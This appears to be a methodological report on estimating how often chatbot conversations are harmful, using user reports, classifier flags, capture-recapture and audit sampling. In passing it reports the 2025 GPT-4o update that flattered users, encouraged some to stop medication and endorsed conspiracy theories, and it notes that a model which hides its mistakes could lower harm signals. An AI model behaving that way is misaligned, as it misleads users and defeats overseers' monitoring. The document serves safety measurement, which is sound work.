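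These data came from complete histories, so selection for review could not bias the comparison. The topics users asked about could still differ between the models, and the test-negative design would not solve that problem. If a shift toward questions about symptoms doubled the rate of harm, it would also double the odds ratio, unless complaints about harmless outputs doubled too. Comparing the models separately for each topic would help.

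Randomly assigning users to a version solves this problem more thoroughly. Apart from chance differences, both versions then get the same kinds of users asking the same kinds of questions in the same period. But random assignment does not control what happens afterwards. One version may still refuse more requests, give harmful answers that are harder to spot, or set off the classifier more often. Boyer and colleagues make a similar point about trials like the one in Yogyakarta.

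Random assignment also reduces the need for the test-negative correction. If the same kinds of users have each version, their general readiness to report should be similar, and the company can compare harmful reviews per million conversations. When harmless reviews are equally common under both versions, dividing by them changes almost nothing, as in the typhoid vaccine trial in Malawi. When harmless reviews are more common under one version, the version itself probably caused the difference, and dividing by them could introduce an error. For example, users might report equally readily under both versions, but the new model might refuse more often and so draw more harmless reviews. If the old model produced 200 harmful reviews and the new one 100, the simple ratio of 0.5 would be right and the test-negative odds ratio would be too low.

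The design is therefore most useful when a company cannot or did not randomize, such as when it switches all users to a new model on the same day.

### Errors by reviewers and classifiers

If reviewers miss the same share of harmful conversations under both models, the estimate changes little. Boyer and colleagues prove that a test with no false positives and equal sensitivity in both groups leaves the risk ratio unchanged. In World A, if reviewers judged 30% of the harmful conversations harmless, the odds ratio would be 0.503.

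False positives matter far more, because most reviewed conversations are harmless. If reviewers judged 1% of these to be harmful, the odds ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. At a 4% error rate it would be 0.75, and the improvement would look half as large as it is. A second reviewer could check every conversation that the first judged harmful. This would take little work, since at a 1% error rate there would be about 250 from the old model and 300 from the new one. Neither reviewer should know which model wrote the response.

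Changes to a classifier can cause larger errors. Akpinar and colleagues estimated precision on conversations from outside their own dataset at 76.3% for a multi-stage detector and 38.1% for a simpler one, although the intervals were wide. At those values, the odds that a flagged response is a case are about five times as high with the multi-stage detector. If a company switched to that detector when it released a new model, the new model could seem about five times as harmful as the old one even if the two models behaved identically.

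Keeping the same classifier and threshold does not always keep b, the rate at which appropriate conversations are wrongly flagged, constant. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a test of one supervisory system on 498 conversations from several models. The system wrongly flagged none of the appropriate conversations from Claude Sonnet 4, but 16.3% of those from Gemma 3 1b, a much smaller model. The figures are uncertain because there were so few conversations per model, but b can clearly depend on a model's style as well as on the classifier's settings.

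A company that stores its conversations can run the old classifier, at its old threshold, on the output of both models. This removes the effect of the classifier upgrade. Reviewers would still have to check whether the old classifier performs equally well on the new model's writing.

### Which harmless conversations should serve as controls

A good control is equally common with or without the new model, and users report it for much the same reasons as they report harm. These two requirements often conflict.

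Complaints about refusals are poor controls because developers often change how readily a model refuses. Complaints about billing or a frozen screen avoid this problem, but the number of people who report a double charge is little help in estimating how many would report dangerous medical advice.

The best controls are probably conversations flagged for suspected harm that reviewers then clear. For example, a user might report a drug dose as dangerous, and a clinician might find that it was correct. That user had the same motive as someone reporting a dose that was dangerous, and may have been no better at telling whether the dose was safe. The two users are the closest equivalent to two patients with the same fever. These controls can still fail if the new model gives more cautious advice in general, because it would then cause fewer false alarms as well as less harm.

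Careful selection of controls can correct the odds ratio in the example with extra refusals. Suppose 995 of the old model's 4,995 harmless reviews concern refusals, as do 11,990 of the new model's 19,990. Without those reviews, the odds of harm are 200 to 4,000 for the old model and 200 to 8,000 for the new one, so the odds ratio is 0.5 again. The company should set the rule for excluding conversations before it sees the results, because otherwise an analyst could choose the controls that produce a preferred result.

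Research on pneumococcal disease suggests another option. The vaccines cover only some strains of the bacterium, and Boyer and colleagues describe infections with the other strains as ideal controls. An AI company could similarly use confirmed reports of a harm that an update was not meant to affect as controls. If the update changes only how a model discusses self-harm, confirmed reports of defamation could show whether users have become more willing to report real harm. This would be a variation on the design, because the controls would be harmful conversations rather than harmless ones. The company would also need evidence that the update did not affect defamation, since changes to a language model often have side effects.

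### Analysing each route to review separately

User reports and classifier flags need separate analyses, for the same reason that COVID-19 researchers should separate people tested for symptoms from those tested for other reasons. Suppose the reviews in World A all came from user reports, and a classifier then flags more conversations that no user reported. The classifier catches the same share of each model's harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones from each.

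| Route | Old model, harmful / harmless | New model, harmful / harmless | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 200 / 4,995 | 200 / 9,995 | 0.50 |
| Classifier flags | 300 / 500 | 150 / 500 | 0.50 |
| Both combined | 500 / 5,495 | 350 / 10,495 | 0.37 |

User reports and classifier flags each give the right answer when analyzed separately, but their combined counts do not. Most harmless conversations come from user reports, which doubled, while many of the harmful ones come from the classifier, which doesn't depend on users' readiness to report. Combining the counts therefore corrects the classifier's cases for a change that didn't affect them.

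Wang and colleagues found that standard analyses of trials like the one in Yogyakarta can be biased if the intervention changes care-seeking more in some areas than in others, and they propose an estimator that allows for this variation. The same bias can arise with flagged conversations if an intervention changes flagging more in some countries or types of customer than in others. An AI company could calculate an odds ratio for each country and average their logarithms, provided that each country has enough cases.

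Conversations that are both reported and flagged belong in both analyses. If the company counted each one only under the route that found it first, a faster classifier would remove harmful conversations from the user-report analysis and lower *a* for that route, even if users behaved exactly as before. Randomly audited conversations need no test-negative correction, so the company can compare their harmful shares directly, as Yu and colleagues recommend for people tested under mandatory screening.

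### Checks that could expose a failure

The separate estimates can also be checked against each other. If the new model attracts extra complaints about refusals, user reports will give an odds ratio of 0.25 while classifier flags still give 0.5. Yu and Jewell planned a similar comparison between the two groups in the Ebola vaccine study. Agreement between the estimates is reassuring because users and classifiers tend to make different mistakes, but both could miss the same subtle harm.

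A company can also compare a model with itself. If the old model ran unchanged for two months, the true effect of the version is zero, so the odds ratio between those months should be close to 1. A clear departure from 1 would suggest that users, reviewers or classifiers had changed, or that people had started to use the model for different things. With enough cases, even a small departure is informative.

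Another check is to look for differences between users before the new model exists. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes research on influenza vaccination and hospital admissions among older people. Vaccinated people had fewer admissions during the influenza season, but the association was nearly the same before the season began, when the vaccine could not have caused it. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore came from healthier people choosing to get vaccinated.

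An AI company could compare users who later chose the new model with those who did not, using their reviewed conversations from the month before its launch. All users still had the old model then, so the odds ratio should be 1. If it were 0.7, the later switchers already had lower odds of harm among their reviewed conversations, and a similar odds ratio after the launch would not be evidence that the new model is safer.

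If the company assigns versions at random and its service is large, it can test directly whether the version changes the rate of harmless complaints. Boyer and colleagues note that vaccine trials could similarly test whether a vaccine changes the rate of test-negative illness, but are often too small to rule out modest effects. A service with millions of conversations would have thousands of complaints reviewed and found harmless for each version. The company could also sort these by subject to see whether any difference comes from refusals, formatting or something else.

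None of these checks can confirm that a and b changed by the same factor. The company can instead calculate how far this assumption would have to fail to overturn its conclusion. In World A, the odds ratio of 0.5 would be consistent with no improvement if harmful conversations from the new model were 20 times as likely as harmless ones to reach review, instead of 40 times. That possibility deserves serious consideration if the company has just moved its report button.

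### A cheap monitor of relative change

The best argument for the design is that it saves reviewers a lot of reading. To find 200 harmful conversations from each model by random sampling in World A, they would have to read about 200,000 conversations from the old model and 400,000 from the new one. The test-negative comparison uses 15,390 conversations that they have already reviewed for other reasons. After one week, with about 50 conversations per model judged harmful, the interval for the odds ratio would be roughly 0.34 to 0.74. That is precise enough to detect a halving or doubling of harm, if the assumptions hold.

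Focusing on change also avoids some problems with absolute figures. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than levels when reporting biases are stable. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, they used an AI system to search the AI Incident Database. The estimated number of cases rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because some entries described many cases at once. The test-negative design requires a weaker assumption than stable reporting, since the reporting rate can change as long as it changes equally for harmful and harmless conversations.

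Developers also need early warnings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later, after many complaints on social media. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this problem was unusually easy to notice and share. OpenAI made no comparable public response at the time to accounts of users developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation. The researchers propose collecting and combining reports systematically, and suggest that a developer could return to the previous model if reports showed a pattern of dangerous flattery in a new one.

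The test-negative odds ratio could be one of the signals in such a system, though flattery would be hard to measure this way. Users may enjoy flattery and not report it, while still reporting ordinary mistakes. The odds ratio would then fall as the model became more dangerous. The signal would be more trustworthy for harms that users or classifiers recognize reliably, such as abusive language.

An overall figure can also hide a problem that affects only some people. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors first noticed cases, and only later analysis of the reports showed that the increased risk was limited to younger men. A company should therefore calculate the odds ratio separately for major topics and groups of users where it has enough data.

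A sensible rule would be to order an audit whenever the odds ratio rises well above 1, the two routes disagree, or harmless reviews suddenly change. A fall in the odds ratio is not a good reason for the company to cancel a planned audit, since a new model that refuses more requests or hides its mistakes better could also lower it.

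## Correcting the estimate with knowledge of who reports

A company that knew how many times more likely harmful conversations are to reach review than harmless ones could calculate the prevalence of harmful conversations from those it reviewed. That ratio, a/b, depends partly on how people react to harm, so research on reporting behaviour might supply it. So far, researchers have learned much more about ratings and ordinary dissatisfaction than about reports of harm.

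### How often people give feedback

Few people rate responses unless asked. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. By contrast, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) recorded 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%) in a trial where 11 participants gave feedback on each completed analysis.

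The interface also matters in ways beyond the prominence of the report button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes feedback tools that gave no lasting confirmation of a rating, which left users unsure whether it had gone through.

Rated conversations can also differ from the rest. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how Americans used Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled about 100,000 conversations from all traffic and another 100,000 from those with a rating. Because the rated sample might have strong selection bias, the researchers used it only for the ratings and relied on the first sample for most of their analysis.

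An overall feedback rate like 2% says little about harmful conversations, because when harm is rare, nearly all feedback concerns harmless ones.

### Whether harm makes a report more likely

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that ratings can miss a harm that users enjoy, even though a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, whose feedback and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training, which it believes probably made the flattery worse.

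The Claude.ai study *Who's in Charge?* suggests that users' ratings depend on whether they recognize the harm. Among rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and well below average when they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. The first group may have been served just as badly, but most of them still believed what the model had told them.

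These figures describe whether ratings are positive or negative. Harmful conversations that users like can still draw complaints at a higher rate than harmless ones if users rate the harmful ones more often. Suppose users rate 5% of ordinary conversations and give a thumbs-down in a fifth of those ratings, so that 1% of ordinary conversations get a thumbs-down. If they rate 15% of flattering conversations and give a thumbs-down in a tenth of those ratings, 1.5% of flattering conversations get one.

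Some evidence suggests that ratings do cluster in this way. Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, but in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025. The researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of data directly, and the months differ, but a twentyfold gap is too large to ignore.

The study is less informative about harm that users request, because its first step screened out conversations with malicious intent. Users who asked for harmful content have no reason to complain about it, and reporting it could put their own accounts at risk. Reports also tend to miss harm to third parties, who may never see the conversation. In the study, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and motives, and in some conversations the model told users that their partners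 were narcissistic or abusive.

The overall reporting rate therefore depends on the mix of harms. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain harmful outputs:

- In 300, users notice the harm and object to it, and they report 20% of these conversations.
- In 400, users don't notice the harm, and they report 0.5%, the same rate as for harmless conversations.
- In 300, users asked for the harm, and they report none.

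The company receives 62 reports, so the reporting rate for harmful conversations is 6.2%. If an update removed half of the harm that users notice, reports would fall by 48%, but harm would fall by only 15%. Using the reporting rate from before the update would then give the wrong estimate of harm.

### A model of who gives feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate a system's quality from ratings alone by building assumptions about reporting into a statistical model. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI responses scored by GPT-4. They used 5,000 prompts and their 20,000 responses, and counted a response as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10. By this measure, the true quality was 62.5%.

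They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some responses. Software grouped the prompts into 18 topics by text similarity. For each topic, the simulation randomly picked a probability between 2% and 12% that a satisfied user would leave a rating, and a number between 1 and 10 by which to multiply that probability for dissatisfied users. Users who left a rating always gave the correct one. They rated 16.7% of responses, and only 26.2% of their ratings were thumbs-up.

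The table shows how well several methods recovered the true quality of 62.5%.

| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that were thumbs-up | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
| Model with equal reporting within each topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Model with the same two reporting rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
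| Model with separate rates by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Model with separate rates by topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to ratings from topics where few people leave ratings. It corrects for differences between topics, but dissatisfied users are still overrepresented within each topic. A prior is the range of values a model treats as plausible before it is fitted to the data. The informed priors set the share of responses that satisfied users rate at about 7% and made dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to leave a rating, with a wide margin around each figure. The model was given no such information about quality itself.

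### Why weak priors failed

For each topic, the model sees two useful counts, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, but it has three unknowns. These are the share of satisfactory responses and the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. As with the prevalence of harm, many combinations fit the data equally well. Suppose a topic has 1,000 responses, 40 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down:

| Satisfactory responses | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
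|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 28.6% | 14% | 14% |

More ratings would not show which row was right. The model with equal reporting assumes the last row is right, which is why its interval was narrow and wrong. The model with the same two rates in every topic has enough data to estimate them, but the simulated rates differed between topics, so its estimate was too high.

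Morandi and Viswanathan explain that the weak priors could not show which row was correct, but they were not neutral. Both reporting rates had the same prior, with a mean of about 9%, so it did not reflect that dissatisfied users rate more often. In the simulation, dissatisfied users rated about a third of the responses they saw, and the prior gave an average that high only about a 2% chance. Because the data could not settle the question, even this weak prior influenced the result, and the model tended to attribute the many thumbs-down to poor quality.

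### How far the result can be trusted

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new reporting rates. The interval from the informed model contained the true quality every time, while the interval from the model that assumed equal reporting never did. The informed intervals were not very precise, typically spanning about 40 percentage points.

Changing the strength of the bias changed which estimate was more accurate. When the multiplier for dissatisfied users could reach 30, the raw share of thumbs-up was off by 43 points and the informed model by 12.9. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the raw share was off by 2.5 points and the informed model by 12.5, because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

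The more serious concern is that the informed prior was centred exactly on the true average. The simulation drew satisfied users' rating rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, the same as the prior's centre. That figure is nearly enough to estimate quality with a single division. Thumbs-up made up 26.2% of ratings, and users rated 16.7% of responses, so 4.4% of all responses received a thumbs-up. Dividing by 7% gives a quality of 62%, closer to the truth than the full model's estimate. An assumed rate of 5% would have given 87%, and 10% would have given 44%.

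A real company would not know this average. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using an analytics dashboard to set the centres of the priors. The company would double its thumbs-up rate to get the rate for satisfied users, and divide thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the multiplier. Both rules assume that half of the responses are satisfactory, so the model would start from a quality of 50% whatever the dashboard showed. They argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb the error if the true quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. However, the deployment they cite to motivate the method had an estimated quality of 83%, which is outside that range.

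The corrected estimate depends heavily on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating. In the Claude.ai sample used for *Who's in Charge?*, 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions had a thumbs-up. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. If dissatisfied Claude users were 1.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, about 14% of interactions would be unsatisfactory. If they were 6 times as likely, about 4% would be.

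Other features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. The software could not place 49% of the responses in any topic, and the researchers dropped them because estimates from sparse groups are unreliable. In real traffic, such responses could include answers to the unusual requests that matter most for safety. The simulated users also rated responses far more often than the 0.5% to 5% that the paper gives for real services. They never gave a thumbs-up to a bad response, whereas real people did so with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

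The experiment shows that information about reporting can help when it is roughly right. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking how much the estimate moves when the priors change, and comparing the estimate with a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged. They also argue that the priors can carry over to new models as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. That seems too optimistic, because a model that flatters people or hides its mistakes better can change how they rate it.

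### Why rare harm is harder

An error of 8 percentage points may be tolerable for a quality of 62.5%, but it is nearly 80 times a prevalence of 0.1%. For rare harm, an error in the assumed a/b also carries over almost fully to the prevalence. In the earlier worked example, 3.85% of reviewed conversations were harmful, and the implied prevalence falls in proportion as a/b rises:

| Assumed a/b | Implied prevalence |
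|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85% |
| 10 | 0.40% |
| 40 (the true value) | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.04% |

If we assume harmful conversations are 10 to 100 times as likely as harmless ones to reach review, we can only narrow the prevalence to between 0.04% and 0.40%.

Suppose a company knew a/b about as well as the informed model assumed it knew the multiplier for dissatisfied users, to within a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Even if its best guess of 40 were exactly right, the company could only place the prevalence between 0.03% and 0.32%. That would show that harm affects fewer than one conversation in 100, but not whether the service had met a target of one in 1,000.

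The company can calculate b quite accurately from its own traffic, but to measure a, it needs a set of harmful conversations that it found without relying on user reports. It can then check how many of them users reported.

### Estimating missed harm from overlapping reports

A classifier can supply such a set. Suppose that in one month it finds 500 conversations that reviewers confirm as harmful. Users report 100 harmful conversations that month, and 50 of these are among the 500, so users report 10% of the harmful conversations the classifier finds. If they also report 10% of those it misses, their 100 reports are 10% of all harmful conversations, and the total is 1,000.

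This method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. With two lists, the estimate is the size of the first multiplied by the size of the second, divided by the overlap:

500 × 100 / 50 = 1,000

| | Users reported | Users did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 50 | 450 |
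| Classifier missed | 50 | unknown, estimated at 450 |

The company has found 550 harmful conversations, and the method adds an estimated 450 that nobody found. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives the formula for the empty cell, which multiplies the two single-capture counts and divides by the count captured both ways, or 450 × 50 / 50. Chapman's slightly different formula corrects for small counts and gives a total of 991, with a 95% interval of about 810 to 1,170. If the service handled a million conversations that month, the prevalence would be about 0.1%.

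Unlike the previous method, this one needs no outside guess about how often people report harm, but the lists must be accurate and cover the same conversations in the same period. The company must also match reports to flags correctly, which should be easy if both include the conversation's identification number. If it failed to match 10 of the 50 shared conversations, the estimate would rise to 1,250.

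Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, false entries in the other divide the estimate by that list's precision. The same happens here if the false entries appear on only one list. If reviewers wrongly confirmed another 25 user reports that the classifier had not flagged, users would seem to have reported 125 harmful conversations, and the estimate would be 1,250 instead of 1,000.

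### When the routes are not independent

The main assumption is that users are equally likely to report harm whether or not the classifier caught it. This assumption often fails because some harm is more obvious. Suppose 1,750 conversations are harmful, 250 blatantly and 1,500 subtly. The classifier catches 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Users report one in five of the blatant ones and one in 30 of the subtle ones.

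| | All harmful | Classifier found | Users reported | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 250 | 200 | 50 | 40 | 250 |
| Subtle | 1,500 | 300 | 50 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Combined | 1,750 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |

The combined counts are the same as before, so the estimate is again 1,000, which is 750 too low. Most of the overlap comes from blatant harm, so each route seems to catch a larger share of harmful conversations than it does. Estimating blatant and subtle harm separately gives the right total, because the two routes are independent within each kind. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops estimators that need independence only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. An AI company could use topic, language and type of harm as those characteristics, but it may have no good record of how obvious each harm was.

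Using two classifiers as the two lists would probably make this problem worse. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested whether two detectors of AI-written text make independent mistakes. Of 1.77 million English pages by human writers, both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. But on text that AI had helped to write, their misses were correlated (0.27 in one dataset and 0.18 in another). The researchers note that this biases their estimate of AI-written content downwards. Two harm classifiers could likewise have unrelated false alarms and still miss the same harmful conversations.

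Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the classifier catches 500, but it hides some of the harmful responses before users read them. Users then report 5% of the conversations it catches and 15% of those it misses. They still report 100 conversations, but only 25 are on both lists, so the estimate is 2,000.

The overlap could also be small because people and AI systems notice different faults. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into AI responses and had models revise the responses with and without a simulated user's comment. They selected cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the error. An AI judge preferred the corrected version in 80.9% of these cases when a small model made the revisions, but in only 54.6%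 when a larger model did. With comments from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%, although human checkers often disagreed with the automatic decisions about which revisions had fixed the problem. The errors were mostly ordinary mistakes, so the result only weakly suggests that a classifier built on a language model could miss some of the harm that users are best at spotting.

A company may therefore not know whether its estimate is too high or too low. It can calculate how the estimate changes with the odds ratio between the two routes, which is 1 if the routes are independent. The estimated number of conversations that both routes missed is 450 multiplied by this ratio.

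| Odds ratio between the routes | Missed by both | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 225 | 775 |
| 1 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 5,050 |

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recommends this kind of check and reports that lists in human rights research tend to be positively dependent. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) provides intervals that allow for a stated amount of dependence. The limits on the odds ratio must still come from knowing how the routes work, because the three observed counts fit any value equally well.

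*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how easily such a failure can go unnoticed. The study used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs, and compared the estimates with the true counts. When three logs lost records independently, the 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time. In another simulation, the logs lost a fifth more records of the actions that one log could never capture. The intervals barely widened, but they contained the true count only 19% of the time.

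The method worked better in a live test with real losses, where the interval contained the true value in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 90%. The test combined logs of the agents' activity with a separate record of what had changed by the end. Without that record, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the 277 runs. This suggests an AI company would gain more from adding a different kind of source, such as complaints from outside the service, than from adding another similar classifier. Precision may still be a problem. Theodoro describes earlier work that applied capture-recapture to AI judges to count labelling errors, and the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count.

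With three or more lists, analysts can allow some of them to depend on each other. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes a common approach that models dependence between lists but assumes no interaction among all of them at once. This assumption is hard to interpret when there are many lists, and some forms of dependence make the total impossible to estimate.

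### Harm that neither route can detect

The estimate can still be correct when users never report some kinds of harm. Suppose we add to the original 1,000 harmful conversations another 1,000 that produced deepfakes at the user's request. Nobody reports these, but the classifier catches half of them, the same share as for other harm. It now finds 1,000 harmful conversations, users still report 100, and 50 are on both lists. The estimate is 2,000, which is correct. The method works as long as either the classifier or user reporting has the same chance of catching each harmful conversation, whether or not the other catches it.

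If the classifier cannot recognize the deepfakes at all, the counts remain 500, 100 and 50. The estimate stays at 1,000, with the same interval of about 810 to 1,170, even though there are 2,000 harmful conversations. No calculation from these lists could reveal the other 1,000, and the company would find them only by reading unflagged conversations.

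## Measuring the rate by sampling conversations that nobody flagged

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations shows how much harm users and classifiers miss. A company can add this to the harm it found among flagged conversations. The method requires no assumption about how people report, and the sample can be small compared with the traffic.

### Combining flagged and unflagged conversations

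The estimate weights the harm rate in each kind of traffic by its share of the total:

prevalence = (flagged share × harm rate among flagged) + (unflagged share × harm rate in the unflagged sample)

In the main example, reviewers found 200 harmful conversations among 5,195 flagged ones and left the 994,805 unflagged ones unread. Suppose they read a random sample of 20,000 unflagged conversations and find 16 harmful ones, a rate of 0.08%. Flagged conversations contribute 0.52% × 3.85%, or 0.02%, to the overall rate, and unflagged ones contribute 99.48% × 0.08%, or 0.08%. The total is 0.1%, which matches the true prevalence.

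Reviewers read every flagged conversation, so sampling error comes only from the unflagged ones. The 95% interval for the prevalence is roughly 0.06% to 0.14%. Without assumptions, the flagged conversations alone were consistent with any prevalence from 0.02% to 99.5%. The sample also gives an estimate of about 20% for *a*, the chance that a harmful conversation gets flagged, because 200 of the estimated 996 harmful conversations were flagged. The range for *a* is 14% to 33%.

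A random sample of 20,000 conversations from all traffic, flagged or not, would have a margin of error of about 0.044 percentage points, compared with 0.039 for the combined estimate. Flags add little precision because they catch only a fifth of the harm. If they caught four fifths, the combined estimate's margin would fall to about 0.02 points. The company should set a cutoff date after which new reports don't change a conversation's status, to avoid counting any conversation twice.

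### Sample sizes for rarer harms

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many harmful conversations it finds. Estimating the rate to within 50% of its value takes about 15 harmful conversations, and estimating it to within 20% takes about 96.

| Harm rate | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one case | Sample to get within 50% | Sample to get within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
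| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 15 million | 96 million |

These figures apply when the sample is a small part of the traffic. At a rate of 0.001%, the service in the example would have only about ten unflagged harmful conversations a month, and reviewers would need to read most of the traffic to estimate that number to within 50%. The company could instead pool samples from many months. Even if reviewers find no harmful conversations in a sample of 20,000, they can rule out rates above about 0.015% with 95% confidence.

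Very rare harms still matter to large services. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its own sampling experiments were limited to rates of about one in 200,000 messages or higher.

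Researchers can study some of these harms by generating responses instead of waiting for them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found prompts that led to a harmful response only after 10,000 or more attempts. It proposes drawing responses from a less safe model and reweighting them to estimate how often the original model would produce the harm. The weighted-ensemble method keeps the original model but devotes more computation to the most informative partial responses. Both methods estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare output, but to estimate the output's prevalence, a company would also need to know how often users send the prompts that lead to it.

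### Sampling riskier conversations more often

A classifier can help an audit find more cases even if it is too unreliable to decide what is harmful. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. The system gives each item a sampling weight:

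weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly popularity and risk raise an item's chance of selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small positive number ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item without a score gets a typical score, such as the day's median. The probability p that a given draw selects an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

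The system then corrects for the unequal chances with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943:

prevalence = sum of (views / p) over the violating items drawn ÷ sum of (views / p) over all items drawn

An item that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much each time it is drawn, so its average contribution to each sum does not depend on its risk score. As long as the probabilities are known and none is zero, a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in a large sample. User reports also select conversations with unequal probabilities, but reweighting cannot correct for this because nobody knows those probabilities, and for some harms they are zero.

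A simple version for chat sorts conversations into two levels of risk. Suppose a classifier gives raised scores to 50,000 of the 994,805 unflagged conversations, and those 50,000 include 600 of the 800 harmful ones.

| | Raised score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 50,000 | 944,805 |
| Harmful conversations | 600 | 200 |
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful conversations expected in the sample | 120 | 2.1 |
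| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 5 | 94.5 |

The raw harm rate in this sample is 0.61%, more than seven times the true rate of 0.08%. Weighting each harmful case by the number of conversations it represents corrects this, giving 120 × 5 + 2.1 × 94.5, or about 800 harmful conversations. Reviewers find over seven times as many cases as in a simple random sample of the same size, but the margin of error for the number of harmful conversations shrinks only from about 390 to 290. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two or so low-score cases, which each represent 94.5 conversations.

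At Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues varied γ, which controls how much influence the score has. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 increased the share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. When they made the risk score much worse at recognizing violations, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 63%.

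Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports across Pinterest's policies. Confirmed reports exclude false ones, so false reports cannot explain the weak correlation. Dobi and colleagues point to gaps in what users report and to categories too rare to yield many reports. Chat services have the same problems, which is a good reason to doubt that confirmed reports would follow the true rate there.

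However, Pinterest measures content that people post, not chatbot output. One post can have a million views, so it makes sense to weight posts by views, and a single label covers all of those views. A chatbot's response usually has one reader, so a chat service would give every conversation equal weight apart from its risk score. It would also have to label each conversation separately, and the harm may depend on many earlier messages.

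### Correcting for errors by the judge

Reading 20,000 conversations takes people a long time, so companies increasingly use an AI model as the judge. When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can produce a badly wrong estimate. Let r be the judge's recall, the share of harmful conversations that it recognizes, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless ones that it calls harmful. Then:

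measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

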